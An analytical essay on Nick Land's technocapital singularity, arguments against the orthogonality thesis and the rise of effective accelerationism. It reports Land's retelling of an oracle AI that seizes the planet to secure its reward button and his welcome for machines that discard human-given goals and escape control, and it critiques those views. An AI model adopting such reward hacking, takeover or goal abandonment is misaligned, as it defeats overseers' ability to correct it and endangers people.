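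This objection applies less to other dangers on the list, which need mostly software. A dictator whose army and civil service were loyal machines would no longer need human supporters, who could desert. People might also gradually hand decisions to AI to keep up with rivals who did, until human choices no longer mattered much. Neither danger requires a misaligned machine or a sudden jump in intelligence.

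The researchers argue that an aligned superintelligence could not handle all this later, because some opportunities would already be gone. People could use AI to seize power before superintelligence arrives, and they would then control it. Agreements to share power are also easier to make while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed fifth of the world's power to a one-in-five chance of all of it, but once one of them had won, it would no longer have that reason to share. The researchers admit that it would be very hard to make the winner keep the promise.

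Some AI-risk writers propose slowing the explosion by speeding up progress on algorithms now, although this means moving faster towards what they fear. Faster progress now would leave less room for improvement later, so the change would begin earlier but be less abrupt. Good had favoured computer simulation for a similar reason in 1959. The proposal helps only if people use the extra years to prepare.

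## What does Nick Land mean by a technocapital singularity?

Nick Land's technocapital singularity is the point at which capitalism and its machines improve themselves without any need for people. He thinks the intelligence explosion leading to it started about five hundred years ago, when trade and technology began to speed each other up, whereas AI-risk writers mostly expect one to start in a laboratory at some future date. Land regards capitalism and AI as a single process, rather than seeing AI as something capitalism happened to invent.

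Land set out this idea over more than twenty years. "Machinic Desire" (1993) and "Meltdown" (1994), both collected in *Fanged Noumena*, mix philosophy with cyberpunk science fiction and can be very hard to follow. "Teleoplexy" (2014) is a set of abstract notes. The clearest version is *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017). Land opposed capital at first. Tuomas (2022), in *Akseleracijos ekstazė*, a Lithuanian study of Land's idea of capital, notes that a 1988 essay encouraged a feminist revolt against it. Land became enthusiastic about capital in the early 1990s, after taking up the philosophy of Deleuze and Guattari.

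### The opening of "Meltdown"

"Meltdown" begins, "The story goes like this: Earth is captured by a technocapital singularity". Land does not define the term, but "captured" suggests a planet caught in the pull of something larger, so the singularity affects events long before they reach it.

Land writes that this happened as "renaissance rationalization and oceanic navigation lock into commoditization take-off". In other words, the methods of calculation that spread in Renaissance Europe combined with long sea voyages, and the production of goods for sale began to sustain its own growth. Land places this takeoff in the age of sailing ships, while AI-risk writers place takeoff in the future.

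In the next sentence, technology and commerce keep accelerating each other, which "crumbles social order in auto-sophisticating machine runaway". Machinery that makes itself more sophisticated breaks up older ways of life without anyone intending it. Then markets "learn to manufacture intelligence", and politics becomes more paranoid and "tries to get a grip". Governments increase surveillance and control, but the process always moves faster than they do.

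Land then credits world trade with destroying the Holy Roman Empire, Napoleon's trading system, two German Reichs and the Soviet bloc. This history is selective, since the Soviet Union did much to destroy the Third Reich.

The essay also lists the years 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948, 1980, 1996, 2004, 2008, 2010 and 2011 as thresholds on the way to the singularity. Each gap is half as long as the one before, shrinking from 256 years to 1. If the halving continued, infinitely many more thresholds would fit in before 2012, the year in which *Fanged Noumena*'s editors say Land's circuit reaches infinite density, though no singularity occurred that year. Yudkowsky's early argument about computers that design faster computers relied on the same arithmetic. Land does not say what happened in any of the listed years, so the dates seem to come from the halving rather than from history.

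### A circuit and its host

The 2017 essay describes capitalism as a positive feedback circuit in which "commercialization and industrialization mutually excite each other". A merchant who reaches more customers can pay for machinery, and the cheaper goods it makes reach more customers still. "Meltdown" also describes the effect on workers. Employers see machines as a substitute for paid labour, so they split jobs into smaller and smaller steps. They began with pedals and levers, moved on to timed production lines, and now put people in computer-run environments that capture each small adjustment a worker makes. Owners are constrained too, because they benefit only as long as they maximise profit. Land thinks the circuit escaped even their nominal control in the late nineteenth century.

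As the circuit tightens, it relies less on anything outside it. "Mankind is its temporary host, not its master," Land writes. In "Machinic Desire," he uses an analogy to show what he expects to happen to a host. The chemist Graham Cairns-Smith suggested that crystals in clay were the first things on Earth to copy themselves. In his theory, carbon molecules began as part of the crystals' machinery, gradually took over the copying, and eventually no longer needed the crystals. Moravec, the roboticist whom the Extropians admired, thought a similar change was now under way, with human beings in the position of the clay. But Cairns-Smith's theory is a conjecture, and even if it is true, it shows only that such a takeover can happen.

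Land's essay "Teleoplexy" makes the same point about means and ends. People make tools for their own purposes, but as capitalism develops, more and more resources go into improving the means of production instead of into consumption. Land writes that this process "twists the tool into itself, making the machine its own end" (quoted in Amy Ireland's 2017 essay for Urbanomic). He calls the process teleoplexy and defines it as a self-reinforcing "cybernetic intensification" (quoted on the site Neon Vagabond). He calls its end point the Techonomic Singularity, from "technological" and "economic".

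Land's claim that trade and industry feed each other resembles the moderate view of growth that Yudkowsky attributed to Hanson. But growth in that view is exponential, with a constant doubling time, while Land's argument requires the doubling time to keep shrinking. His texts contain no measurements of whether it does. According to Non.copyriot's *Nick Land`s Teleoplexia and Capital*, a critical summary of the 2014 essay, he treats productivity, competitiveness and the value of capital as economic signs of the process, and leaves measuring it to future research.

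### Wiener, Deleuze and Guattari

Land took the idea of feedback from cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener founded in the 1940s. Wiener's successors valued negative feedback because it keeps a system steady, and they thought unchecked positive feedback would destroy it. In "Circuitries" (1992), Land objected that they had confused two kinds of runaway. A short-range runaway, such as a loudspeaker howling into its own microphone, grows only until it hits a limit. A long-range runaway changes its own structure as it grows, and so survives as "something redesigned". Land thinks capitalism is a long-range runaway. The distinction would also fit Good's explosion, which has to keep redesigning itself too. But Land offers no way to tell in advance which kind of runaway a process is.

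Land takes his picture of society from *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), the first volume of Deleuze and Guattari's *Capitalism and Schizophrenia*. They describe desire as a kind of production, carried out by connected "machines" with no person in charge. In their account, capitalism pulls people, money and customs loose from their fixed places, which they call deterritorialization, and then ties them down again. Land treats the pulling loose as positive feedback and the tying down as negative feedback. He also relies on a passage in which Deleuze and Guattari ask whether revolutionaries should withdraw from the world market or go further into it, and suggest that revolutionaries "accelerate the process".

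Tuomas finds this reading selective. Deleuze and Guattari describe groups of people freeing themselves from the structures of capital, whereas Land describes capital freeing itself. In their second volume, Deleuze and Guattari warned that deterritorialization can do harm, and Tuomas says Land dismissed the warning rather crudely.

### Why he calls capitalism an artificial intelligence

"Machinic Desire" describes AI as an invader that is "already lurking, in the future" and is drawing people towards it, and denies that AI will first appear in a software laboratory. In "Meltdown", AI arrives by itself before it arrives in the lab. Tuomas quotes a later video interview in which Land says that capitalism and AI are the same phenomenon.

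This depends on a broad idea of intelligence. Ireland connects Land's use of "intelligence" with negentropy, the local build-up of order in a universe that is becoming more disordered. On this view, a system can be intelligent if it organises itself and solves problems, even if nobody inside it understands the whole. Markets do something like this. When a material runs short, its price rises, buyers use less of it, and suppliers look for substitutes, without a planner who knows why. Max More admired the same ability in markets and called it spontaneous order. Land goes further and, in Non.copyriot's account, expects the price system to develop into a technology that can reflect on itself.

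It is reasonable to call a market intelligent if the word covers any process that solves problems, but that does not make the market an agent. Omohundro's chess robot compares possible futures by one goal and acts on the result. Buyers and sellers have many conflicting goals, and a price reflects the outcome of that conflict.

### Land's loop and Good's

| | Good | Land |
|---|---|---|
| What improves itself | A machine that can design better machines | The whole circuit of trade, industry and technology |
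| When it starts | When someone builds the first ultraintelligent machine | Around 1500 |
| Who designs it | People design the first machine, and machines design the rest | Nobody |
| Whether people can steer it | Perhaps, if the first machine is docile | No, though states and others can obstruct it |

Land starts closer to the sceptics than to Good. Like Chollet and Damien Sullivan, he thinks civilisation already improves itself. They took its long record of steady growth as a sign that no explosion was coming, but Land sees the same record as the early part of an explosion.

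Dating the start of the loop to 1500 makes the claim harder to test. Good's argument fails if ultraintelligent machines arrive and don't go on to build better ones. If the process has been running for centuries, even a slow century counts only as a delay. Vincent Le, who has written a book on Land, goes further, arguing in an interview described in his blog post *Capitalism as Singularity* that the technological singularity has already happened.

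Land objects to planning itself. In "Circuitries" he compares it to the belief that a god made the world, and he gives control a new sense, "guidance into the unknown". I. J. Good hoped for a machine that would explain how to keep it under control, but in Land's account nobody is in a position to ask it how.

Land also thinks people cannot steer the process because it shortens the time they have to make decisions. They assume this time is constant, he argues, so by the time a public debate about acceleration begins, it is too late. Forethought's researchers had a similar worry when they imagined the Cuban missile crisis at ten times the speed, but they concluded that people should prepare early.

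In 2013 the left-wing writers Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams proposed keeping technological acceleration and getting rid of capitalism. Land calls this distinction artificial because, by his definition, anything that consistently feeds the acceleration is capital. This settles the argument too easily, since he would have to call a planned economy capitalist if it developed technology faster than markets did.

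### Hyperstition

The Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, the group around Land at Warwick, used the word *hyperstition* in the title of a 1999 issue of its journal, *Abstract Culture*. Tyler, in *The Future Takes Care of Itself*, defines hyperstitions as fictions or ideas that become real by helping to bring about the futures they anticipate. For example, a rumour that a bank will fail can cause a run that makes it fail. "Meltdown" has other examples, saying that a nanotechnological disaster "begins as fictional science" and calling Ronald Reagan's plan for a missile shield in space strategic science fiction.

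Finance is the clearest example of how this could work. Non.copyriot reports Land's point that investors price profits that do not yet exist, and that these estimates then direct real spending. A widely believed forecast of an intelligence explosion could likewise attract money and researchers to AI. Belief in Kurzweil's curve, for instance, would be one reason for the rising spending that his 2001 model assumes. DeepMind's links to the Singularity Summit may be another example.

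If a prediction comes true partly because people acted on it, its success is weaker evidence that the forecaster understood the causes. Warnings are also hard to judge, because a warning that persuades governments to stop AI development may prevent the disaster it describes, while one that makes AI sound powerful may attract people who want that power. Belief in a forecast can bring in funding for more researchers, but it cannot change how fast ideas get harder to find, so it cannot raise the returns to research above the level needed for runaway self-improvement.

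Land also makes a much stronger claim, that the future acts on the past. In "Machinic Desire", quoted in the journal Triple Ampersand (2025), he describes the history of capitalism as "an invasion from the future" by an artificial intelligence that has to build itself out of its enemy's resources. Ireland quotes his argument for reversed time. Physicists tell the future from the past by the increase in disorder, and living things and machines build up order locally, so Land suggests that time runs backwards for them. But they create more disorder elsewhere, as a freezer does when it turns water into ice, so time still runs forwards for them. The defensible part of Land's claim is that people act now on what they expect to happen.

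Some of Land's statements may not be meant as forecasts. Guariento (2017), in *Introduzione al pensiero di Nick Land*, classes "Meltdown" and "Machinic Desire" as hyperstitional texts. If these texts aren't forecasts, the failure of the 2012 date doesn't refute them, but they also give no reason to expect a singularity.

### Can the circuit outgrow its limits?

The art journal e-flux quotes Land as saying "Capitalism has no external limit". Tuomas responds by pointing to the climate crisis. Industry needs energy, materials and a livable climate, and its growth damages some of these. Land could reply that a long-range runaway gets past a limit by turning into something else, but he would have to show that capitalism can do this before the damage stops it. "Meltdown" claims that "Intelligent infections tend their hosts", which suggests that capital will sustain people while it needs them. But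 competition gives firms little reason to protect people, since a firm keeps the profit from polluting and shares the damage with everyone else.

Another limit is social. Land observes that every part of the system encourages people to spend, while the system as a whole has to restrain them because they are also workers, whose wages are a cost. If machines replaced most workers, most customers would lose their incomes. Land expects consumption that produces nothing to matter less and less, but this solves the problem only if firms can profit from selling machinery and materials to one another. A critic in the art magazine Spike thinks the process is already here in a duller form, as a slow erosion of human intellect and a lack of protection for workers, without a singularity.

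By 2014 Land accepted that the process could meet obstacles. Non.copyriot lists states and their intelligence agencies, corporations, very large cities and left-wing accelerationists among them. It also reports his view that capitalism must either break through technologically or collapse. If collapse is possible, the singularity is not inevitable, and his case against trying to steer the process is much weaker.

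### Does Land smuggle in a purpose?

Positive feedback makes a process grow, as in a forest fire, but does not direct it towards a goal. Land gives the process a destination, the emergence of machine intelligence, and Tuomas criticises his vision as teleological, meaning that it explains events by the goal they lead to. Tyler similarly objects that Land inflates a historical tendency into a principle of reality, in which capital becomes an agent. This leaves labour, colonial violence and class conflict out of the explanation. According to Johnson (2013), in *Dark Trajectories*, the critic Benjamin Noys made the related charge that Land treats the logic of one kind of market politics as a fact of nature.

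Land replies that he means *teleonomy*, a word for systems that behave as if they had a goal although nobody gave them one. Biologists can say that a heart is for pumping blood without believing in a designer, because natural selection explains how hearts came to do it. The idea is legitimate, but it only helps Land if markets select for intelligence, and they select for profit. Intelligence and profit often go together, since a firm with better software may beat its rivals, but a firm can also make money by distracting its customers. Natural selection doesn't help Land either, because it doesn't work toward a final stage.

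### Negarestani's charge

In Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), the philosopher Reza Negarestani attacks a different step in the argument. He accepts that large systems produce results nobody intended and that reasoning cannot always control where they go. But he objects that Land treats a prediction of what will win as if it left nothing to argue about, and so replaces reasons with destiny.

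Negarestani argues that selection explains how something survived but does not justify it. Likewise, a price is a signal and not a reason, because it reflects who had power, what was scarce and what people knew, as well as what was worth having. He also distinguishes being selected from being selected *for*, since a trait may be common among the winners only because it came along with something else. Capitalism may therefore have produced intelligent machines without selecting for intelligence. Land argues elsewhere that if getting anything people want requires a certain kind of AI, then that AI is what they really want. Negarestani replies that he needs oxygen to write, but that does not make oxygen what he wants.

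He also complains that Land leaves critics no way to be right. "Meltdown" describes humanity as a "drag" on capital and governments that resist as paranoid, so Land can dismiss any objection as part of the resistance his theory predicts.

Le had defended Land in a 2019 essay that Negarestani discusses. Le argued that the rules of human reasoning may be a human prejudice, which superior intelligences will filter out better than debate can, so only time will tell. Negarestani replies that Le is giving a reason while claiming that reasons are obsolete.

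Negarestani's argument does not refute Land's prediction that capital will escape human control, because an unjustified outcome can still happen. But Land also gives advice. In his 2017 essay, he writes that the point of analysing capitalism is "to do more of it", and the fact that a process will probably win is not enough to justify that advice. Negarestani would rather have institutions that can question powerful systems and correct their mistakes, and he describes thinking as the design of the steering gear. He does not explain how to build such institutions quickly enough to keep up with the process Land describes.

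## Would a self-improving mind keep the goals it was given?

Land also has an argument about minds, separate from his history of markets, which he aimed at the AI-risk writers in posts on his blog *Outside in* from 2013 onwards. He agrees with them that an intelligence explosion would escape human purposes. They fear that the machines would keep some goal acquired by accident, such as making paperclips, and destroy everything of value in pursuing it. Land expects the machines to abandon any goal imposed on them and pursue intelligence for its own sake, and he welcomes this.

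In "Pythia Unbound", Land retells a scenario from Bostrom's colleagues at Oxford. An AI that only answers questions gets a reward whenever its keepers press a button. It behaves well until it can take over the planet and secure its supply of button presses. Then it starts preparing for the expansion of the sun, which might interrupt that supply. AI-risk writers tell the story as a warning. Land sides with the machine and thinks it absurd that a mind able to plan for the death of the sun would still care about a button. Pythia was the priestess of the oracle at Delphi, and Land uses her name for an intelligence that nobody controls.

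### Are the drives the only real goals?

Land's main target is the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. In "Against Orthogonality" he objects that this puts values outside intelligence and treats thinking as only a means of serving them. The post's central claim, quoted in the blogger Malcolm Pollack's *Of Machines and Monkeys* (2017), is that Omohundro's drives, such as self-preservation and gathering resources, "exhaust the domain of real purposes". AI-risk writers regard these drives as means to some further end. Land replies that there is no further end: "Nature has never generated a terminal value except through hypertrophy of an instrumental value." He means that everything creatures want for its own sake began as a means to something else and then outgrew its use.

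Pollack finds the history plausible. If nature is all there is, loyalty, honour and love exist because they helped our ancestors' genes to spread. But the origin of a goal doesn't settle whether it is a real goal now. Parents may love their children because ancestors who did so left more descendants, but adoptive parents love their children too. Land's sentence also counts against his own conclusion. If means regularly become ends, the world contains many ends, and most of them have little to do with Omohundro's drives.

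Land also says that nobody will find "sovereign purposes" by looking outside nature. Pollack, who thinks that only God could supply such a purpose, answers that Land may believe this but cannot know it. AI-risk writers can answer Land without appealing to God, because a paperclip-making machine's goal would be in its circuits, as much a part of nature as hunger. Pollack adds that if nature contains no higher purpose, he is free to choose his own, and he might choose the health and happiness of human societies. Land calls such concerns monkey business, and Pollack says he is "with the monkeys".

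The drives could also remain means to other ends, however strong they became. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, in which Yudkowsky sets out his version, asks readers to imagine an alien who credibly offers a million dollars for every paperclip they make. People who care nothing for paperclips would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of them. A machine that did care about paperclips could use the same skills, and it would also want more intelligence as long as that led to more paperclips.

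An observer might be unable to tell this machine from Land's. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher who has studied Land's posts closely and takes them seriously, points out that a paperclip maker and an AI devoted to human welfare would act almost identically at first. Both would turn much of the Earth into computers, harvest the sun's energy and send self-copying probes across the galaxy. Their behavior might not differ for millions of years, until they began to use the resources they had gathered. She takes this as a reason to think the difference between their goals matters less than people suppose. The similarity also means that a machine's pursuit of intelligence would not be evidence that intelligence was its final goal.

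Both sides appeal to human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever spread our genes, yet people invented contraception. Land concludes that intelligent creatures outgrow the goals imposed on them, and Yudkowsky concludes that designers will fail to install the goals they intend. The evidence fits Yudkowsky's conclusion better. People did stop short of simply spreading their genes, but they didn't all turn to increasing their intelligence, and took up families, religions, football and chess as well as physics.

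### Would the more intelligent mind win?

Land's second step is an argument from competition. He thinks the drive for intelligence comes before the other drives because it improves the pursuit of all of them, and that a mind devoted to improving itself will beat one that has to serve an outside goal. He concludes that even if paperclip makers are possible, they will lose.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an April 2026 essay on LessWrong, a forum where many AI-risk writers publish, defends this step more carefully. It accepts that intelligence does not imply human morality and that very strange minds are possible, but denies that we should expect a mind that keeps improving itself to stay bound to a "semantically thin" goal left over from its training.

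This moves the dispute from what is possible to what is likely, and the two are easy to confuse. In the discussion that followed, one participant described an informal poll in which fourteen of sixteen respondents thought the orthogonality thesis implied little or no relationship between intelligence and goals. The thesis is only that the different combinations of intelligence and goals can exist. Yudkowsky's strong form adds that no goal is especially difficult to combine with intelligence, beyond working out how to achieve it. Neither version is a claim about how often each combination will occur.

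The author's main argument is that a simple goal takes a lot of work to keep. "Paperclip" is a human idea about bent wire. Each time the machine's understanding of physics changes, it has to work out again what counts as a paperclip, and a rival without this burden will pull ahead. Even a small handicap adds up while growth is exponential. Suppose one system doubles its resources every year and another takes 1 per cent longer to double. After a century the first is about twice as large, and after a thousand years it is nearly a thousand times as large.

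But the system with the paperclip goal is handicapped only if it pursues that goal during the race. It could wait until it had won to make paperclips and to decide exactly what they are. Its rival may have a similar handicap, because "intelligence" is at least as hard to define as "paperclip", and a machine that tried to maximise intelligence would have to keep deciding what counted as more of it.

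Competition may not favour intelligence at all. *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, another LessWrong post, compares giving an AI a goal to balancing a pencil on its point. A skilful person may keep the pencil upright for a long time, but eventually a puff of wind will knock it over and it won't right itself. In this account, the AIs that displace the paperclip makers are better at continuing to exist, which doesn't require intelligence, as bacteria show.

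A commenter on the 2026 essay pressed this point, arguing that thinking uses energy, so selection works against any creature that is cleverer than it needs to be. That may be why evolution took so long to produce humans. In the past, greater intelligence has won when it opened up new sources of energy. If those ran out, the winners might be the simplest machines able to spread and copy themselves, which would consume the universe like locusts. Others replied that intelligence helps obtain energy as well as using it, that the cleverest species on Earth has thrived because of it, and that good strategy would matter more than the number of probes in a war with aliens. These replies show that intelligence is often an advantage, but Land needs it to remain one without limit. In "IQ Shredders", Land claims that modern cities attract clever people and leave them with fewer children, which is selection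 against intelligence.

The 2026 essay considers another objection the strongest. Selection needs competitors, so a single system that had defeated all its rivals could keep a foolish goal for ever. The essay answers that such a system would still have to repair itself, control its descendants and prepare for threats it had never met, so it would have to keep getting more intelligent. If it stopped, the essay argues, it would decay like the British Empire, and its parts would start competing again.

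The comparison with an empire is weak. The British had foreign rivals throughout, and no emperor could make officials who shared his intentions exactly. A machine could keep a copy of its original program, compare itself with the copy and undo any changes. Nobody knows whether such checks would work over millions of years, but the author would have to show that they must fail. Also, if a machine has to think to stay in power, its intelligence is still a means of keeping power.

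Land's argument is weakest for the sudden explosion inside one project that Yudkowsky has described. A single system could then get far ahead before it had serious rivals, and competition would have little time to weed out its goal. Land's prediction would be more plausible if many systems improved together over decades, because there would be more selection.

### Gandhi's two pills

AI-risk writers often use a story about Gandhi to explain why a mind would protect its goals. Someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to murder people. He refuses because he doesn't want people to die and can see that some will if he takes it. Omohundro makes the same point with the example of crack cocaine.

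Land complains in "Will-to-Think" that this story is an obstacle to thought, and he changes the pill. His version would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent, but it might also change what he wants, perhaps radically. Gandhi can't predict how, because only someone who had taken the pill could follow the reasoning. This is a better model of self-improvement than the first pill, which changes what Gandhi wants without making him any wiser.

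Land thinks the choice depends on whether there is "anything we trust above intelligence" as a guide to doing the right thing. He thinks any answer except "no" contradicts itself, because whoever gives it is relying on intelligence to decide. He says people cannot even agree to think about the question without having already chosen to think. If some people refuse to think further, he argues, the only question left is who will win, and only the thinkers can consider it without undermining their own position.

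Critics on LessWrong objected that Gandhi has more options than taking or refusing the pill. He could look for other ways to become more intelligent and pick the one least likely to damage his values. He could also put off the decision while he tries to work out what it would mean to preserve them, or what kind of reasoning reaches sound conclusions in ethics. Taylor replied that the pill is unrealistic, and that years of thinking about ethics would also change Gandhi's values. Her critic answered that some philosophers think hard about ethics, conclude that there are no moral facts, and decide to keep the values they have.

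Land's charge of self-contradiction also confuses considering a change with accepting it. Gandhi can think carefully about taking the pill and still refuse it. Nor does trusting intelligence as a guide mean trusting whoever is most intelligent. The cleverest lawyer in town is a poor guide for a client if he works for the other side. Likewise, Gandhi worries that the person who wakes up after taking the pill may not share his goals.

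Land ends by arguing that whatever people consistently want "leads through Pythia", so Pythia is what they really want. Negarestani answers this argument in Triple Ampersand with his example of oxygen.

One part of Land's case survives, and Taylor develops it. Present human values may be too vague to preserve exactly. Asking people how they would prefer computers to be arranged around distant stars is a little like asking a rabbit, because neither has had any experience that settles the question. People could form a preference only by thinking about it, and the thinking would shape the preference. If so, preserving today's values for ever would mean preserving something unfinished.

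### Taylor's obliqueness thesis

Taylor developed this into her own position in 2024, after reviewing a collection of Land's posts. She rejects the strong form of orthogonality, which holds that goals are unrelated to intelligence apart from how hard they are to pursue. She also rejects what she calls the diagonality thesis, that final goals converge on a single point as intelligence increases. She credits Land with the idea of a diagonal but says he never stated it precisely. Her *obliqueness thesis* is that becoming more intelligent tends to change a mind's values without making all minds agree. She also argues, as part of this thesis, that minds don't divide neatly into beliefs that improve with thought and values that thought doesn't change.

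Her first argument is about consistency. It takes an enormous amount of calculation to avoid every trap like the one that keeps Omohundro's traveller driving in circles. Weak minds therefore can't have perfectly consistent goals, while very strong ones will tend towards them, so goals and intelligence are related after all. This is a good point about how consistent a mind's goals will be, but we can infer little from it about what those goals are, since a machine could be perfectly consistent about making paperclips.

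Taylor also points out that beliefs are hard to separate from values. Someone who thinks the chance of rain is one in five will make the same choices about umbrellas and picnics as someone who thinks it is one in three but cares half as much about everything that happens when it rains. In general, a change in an agent's values can offset a change in its beliefs, so that it acts the same way. Since nobody claims that beliefs are independent of intelligence, Taylor doubts that values are. She considers this a weaker argument, because someone could reply that only some parts of a belief change with thought.

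Her argument from *ontology*, a mind's picture of what exists, is stronger. People state their goals in terms of that picture, and learning can change it. If a medieval physician who aimed to keep his patients' four humours in balance learned modern physiology, he would have to decide what he had been aiming at all along. "Health" is an obvious answer, but it doesn't follow from his old goal. Taylor worked on the general problem and knows of no satisfactory method for carrying a goal from an old picture to a new one. This is evidence that the problem is hard, though one commenter thought it only weak evidence that the problem has no solution.

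She also uses *logical induction*, a mathematical model that MIRI researchers developed. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by running a betting market among a growing number of simple programs and settling the bets as proofs come in. Different versions of the market can reach different probabilities for statements that can never be proved or disproved, so more thinking does not bring complete agreement. But each version keeps revising those probabilities to fit its other beliefs, so they don't stay where they began. Taylor thinks the values of real minds may behave similarly. The model describes beliefs, though, so it supports her conclusion about values only if beliefs and values are as hard to separate as she says.

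Taylor guesses that the angle between intelligence and values is about three degrees, which would put her view very close to Land's diagonal. She calls this a rough intuition and isn't sure what the number measures. She compares influencing the far future to steering a boat in a strong current, where ignoring the current and giving up the rudder are both mistakes. She expects superintelligent machines not to care much about humans, and she doesn't think aligning superintelligence with human values should be a priority.

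A commenter objected that her practical conclusion doesn't follow. If superintelligent machines could end up with different values, some much better for people than others, then alignment matters as much as ever. Taylor replied that people would have less influence than AI-risk writers suppose, because any human value would have to be translated, and the translation would change it. The commenter wanted to keep options open, perhaps by pausing AI development, until someone knew whether a good translation was possible. Taylor worried that people who think they might decide the whole future pay too much attention to theories in which they do. Her thesis alone can't settle the disagreement, because three degrees might or might not be enough to allow human survival.

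### Does the winner deserve to win?

Negarestani's point that selection doesn't justify what survives would hold even if Land were right about the outcome. In the post "Hell-Baked", Land writes that "everything of value has been built in Hell", meaning by natural selection, through the deaths of countless creatures. Even if selection did produce everything people value, it also produced smallpox, and people can value what a cruel process made without wanting the cruelty to continue.

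In the comments on *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, the author argues more specifically that a universe full of paperclips would be worthless because paperclips are "dead residue", whereas growing intelligence is the only process known to create new value. When another commenter asked what "value" meant here, the author replied that a valuable universe contains things the most intelligent agent available would find interesting. By that standard, the winners would judge the value of their own universe, even if they were locusts.

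The blogger Scott Alexander accepts much of Land's account of competition but reaches the opposite conclusion. In his essay "Meditations on Moloch" (2014), he imagines a lake with a thousand fish farms. Each farm earns $1,000 a month, but its waste costs every farm on the lake $1 a month, so nobody makes any money. A filter that costs $300 a month would stop a farm's pollution, and if every farmer uses one, each earns $700. If one farmer then switches his filter off, he earns $999 and everyone else drops to $699. The others have the same incentive to switch theirs off, and eventually they all earn nothing again, although all of them preferred the clean lake.

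Alexander finds the same pattern in arms races, markets and evolution. Whenever competitors can gain an advantage by giving up something they value, those who give it up prosper and the rest disappear. He calls this process Moloch, after the god of child sacrifice, and fears that it will eventually eliminate art, love and consciousness. Land describes a very similar process and tells people to join in, but Alexander wants to defeat it. He thinks only a "Gardener" who ruled the whole universe and made it serve human values could permanently stop the competition, and he hopes a superintelligence could take that role.

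So Alexander and Land also disagree about the facts. Alexander's Gardener must keep caring about human beings however intelligent it becomes, and Land says no such mind would. If Taylor is right, the Gardener's values would drift as it learned, though perhaps not so far that people would regret having built it. Some AI-risk writers have adopted Land's name, Pythia, for what they want to prevent, and warn that it would emerge from any flaw in the Gardener's design.

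Alexander's plan also depends on speed. He writes that if several machines began improving themselves rapidly at the same time, people would be "super-doomed", because the machines would be trapped in the same competition as the fish farmers. He hopes one machine will get so far ahead that no rival can ever challenge it. Yudkowsky fears the same sudden lead, because it would leave no time to correct mistakes, and a Gardener with no rivals would be just as hard to remove if its makers had got its goals wrong.

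## What did effective accelerationism take from Land?

Land and Scott Alexander both expected unrestrained competition to destroy much of what people value. The founders of effective accelerationism (e/acc) adopted Land's account of capitalism as a runaway process and welcomed that process, though they disagree about whether it will be good for humans.

### How a joke became a movement

e/acc began online in 2022 among a few people who used false names on Twitter. The best known, Beff Jezos, was the Canadian physicist Guillaume Verdon, who had done research on quantum computing. Forbes revealed his identity, as Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) reports, and he is a co-founder of the company Extropic.

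diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023) gives a listener's rough notes of a live audio discussion in which the founders described how effective accelerationism began. Verdon and another founder, who posted as bayeslord, used to talk on Twitter at three or four in the morning to perhaps twenty listeners. They made fun of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put much of its effort into AI risk. A friend called Zesty turned that movement's name into a joke, which went viral.

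Their motives were partly personal. Verdon said that thinking about the eventual death of the universe had once made him a nihilist, and understanding the forces behind life had pulled him out of it. He thought AI-risk writing had made talented friends miserable, so he designed e/acc to spread optimism. bayeslord was more worried about politics. In 2019 Bostrom had asked how to keep civilisation safe if a future invention made it easy to destroy, and had discussed worldwide surveillance as a possible answer. bayeslord feared that rich donors and AI companies would persuade governments to act on such ideas.

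e/acc's founders were busy and published principles without long defences, which makes their reasoning hard to check. bayeslord thought the lack of defences had helped e/acc spread, because it gave critics less to attack.

### The argument from physics

*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Verdon's fullest early statement, is a list of points that starts with the origin of life. Verdon says life began through dissipative adaptation, a process the physicist Jeremy England has studied. In his summary, matter rearranges itself to extract energy from its surroundings, in ways that help it last and make copies of itself. He concludes that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into entropy.

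He derives evolution and intelligence from the same principle. Two plants turn more sunlight into waste heat than one, so physics favours replication. An animal that can recognise patterns finds more food, so physics favours intelligence as well.

Verdon bases the word "exponentially" on theorems by the physicists Christopher Jarzynski and Gavin Crooks. In simplified form, Crooks's result is:

probability of a process ÷ probability of the same process in reverse = e^s

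Here s is the entropy the process produces, in suitable units. If s is 10, the process is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse. For everyday events, such as an egg breaking, s is so large that nobody ever sees the reverse.

But the theorem compares a process with its own reverse, and Verdon is comparing different futures. For two possible futures, A and B, it implies:

probability of A ÷ probability of B = e^(s_A − s_B) × (probability of A in reverse ÷ probability of B in reverse)

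The first factor favours the future that produces more entropy, but the second can outweigh it. Petrol in a sealed can would produce far more entropy if it burned, yet it can sit for years because nothing sets it alight. So the physics doesn't show that the universe favours whatever uses the most energy, even if that claim is only a forecast.

The forecast also does not single out civilisation. The energy in a barrel of oil ends up as waste heat whether the oil powers a hospital or burns in a ditch, and burning it in a ditch is quicker. Verdon avoids this problem by changing the quantity. In his early points, life converts free energy into entropy, but when he describes e/acc's goals, civilisations convert free energy "to utility at grander and grander scales". Unlike entropy, which physicists can measure, utility depends on what somebody wants.

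### Does physics tell people what to do?

Verdon writes that e/acc aims to follow the "will of the universe" by helping civilisation grow larger and smarter and capture more energy. A reader replied to the notes with a story about a doctor who could treat a woman's cancer but declines, because the universe wills that the nutrients in her body should feed younger living things. The doctor's facts about nutrients are correct, but they give him no reason to let her die. Similarly, a tendency towards greater energy use would not by itself be a reason to promote it.

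Verdon's appeal to physics also creates a problem for him. If the universe makes the growth of intelligence overwhelmingly likely, that growth doesn't need a movement to promote it. If regulators can stop it, physics doesn't determine the outcome, and people have to decide whether they want it.

He could instead make the more modest claim that a civilisation must keep adapting and finding energy if it wants to survive. This is plausible and gives people a reason to act, but the reason comes from their wish to survive, so it supports only growth that helps them survive. Someone who wants humans to survive could accept the claim and still oppose building their replacements.

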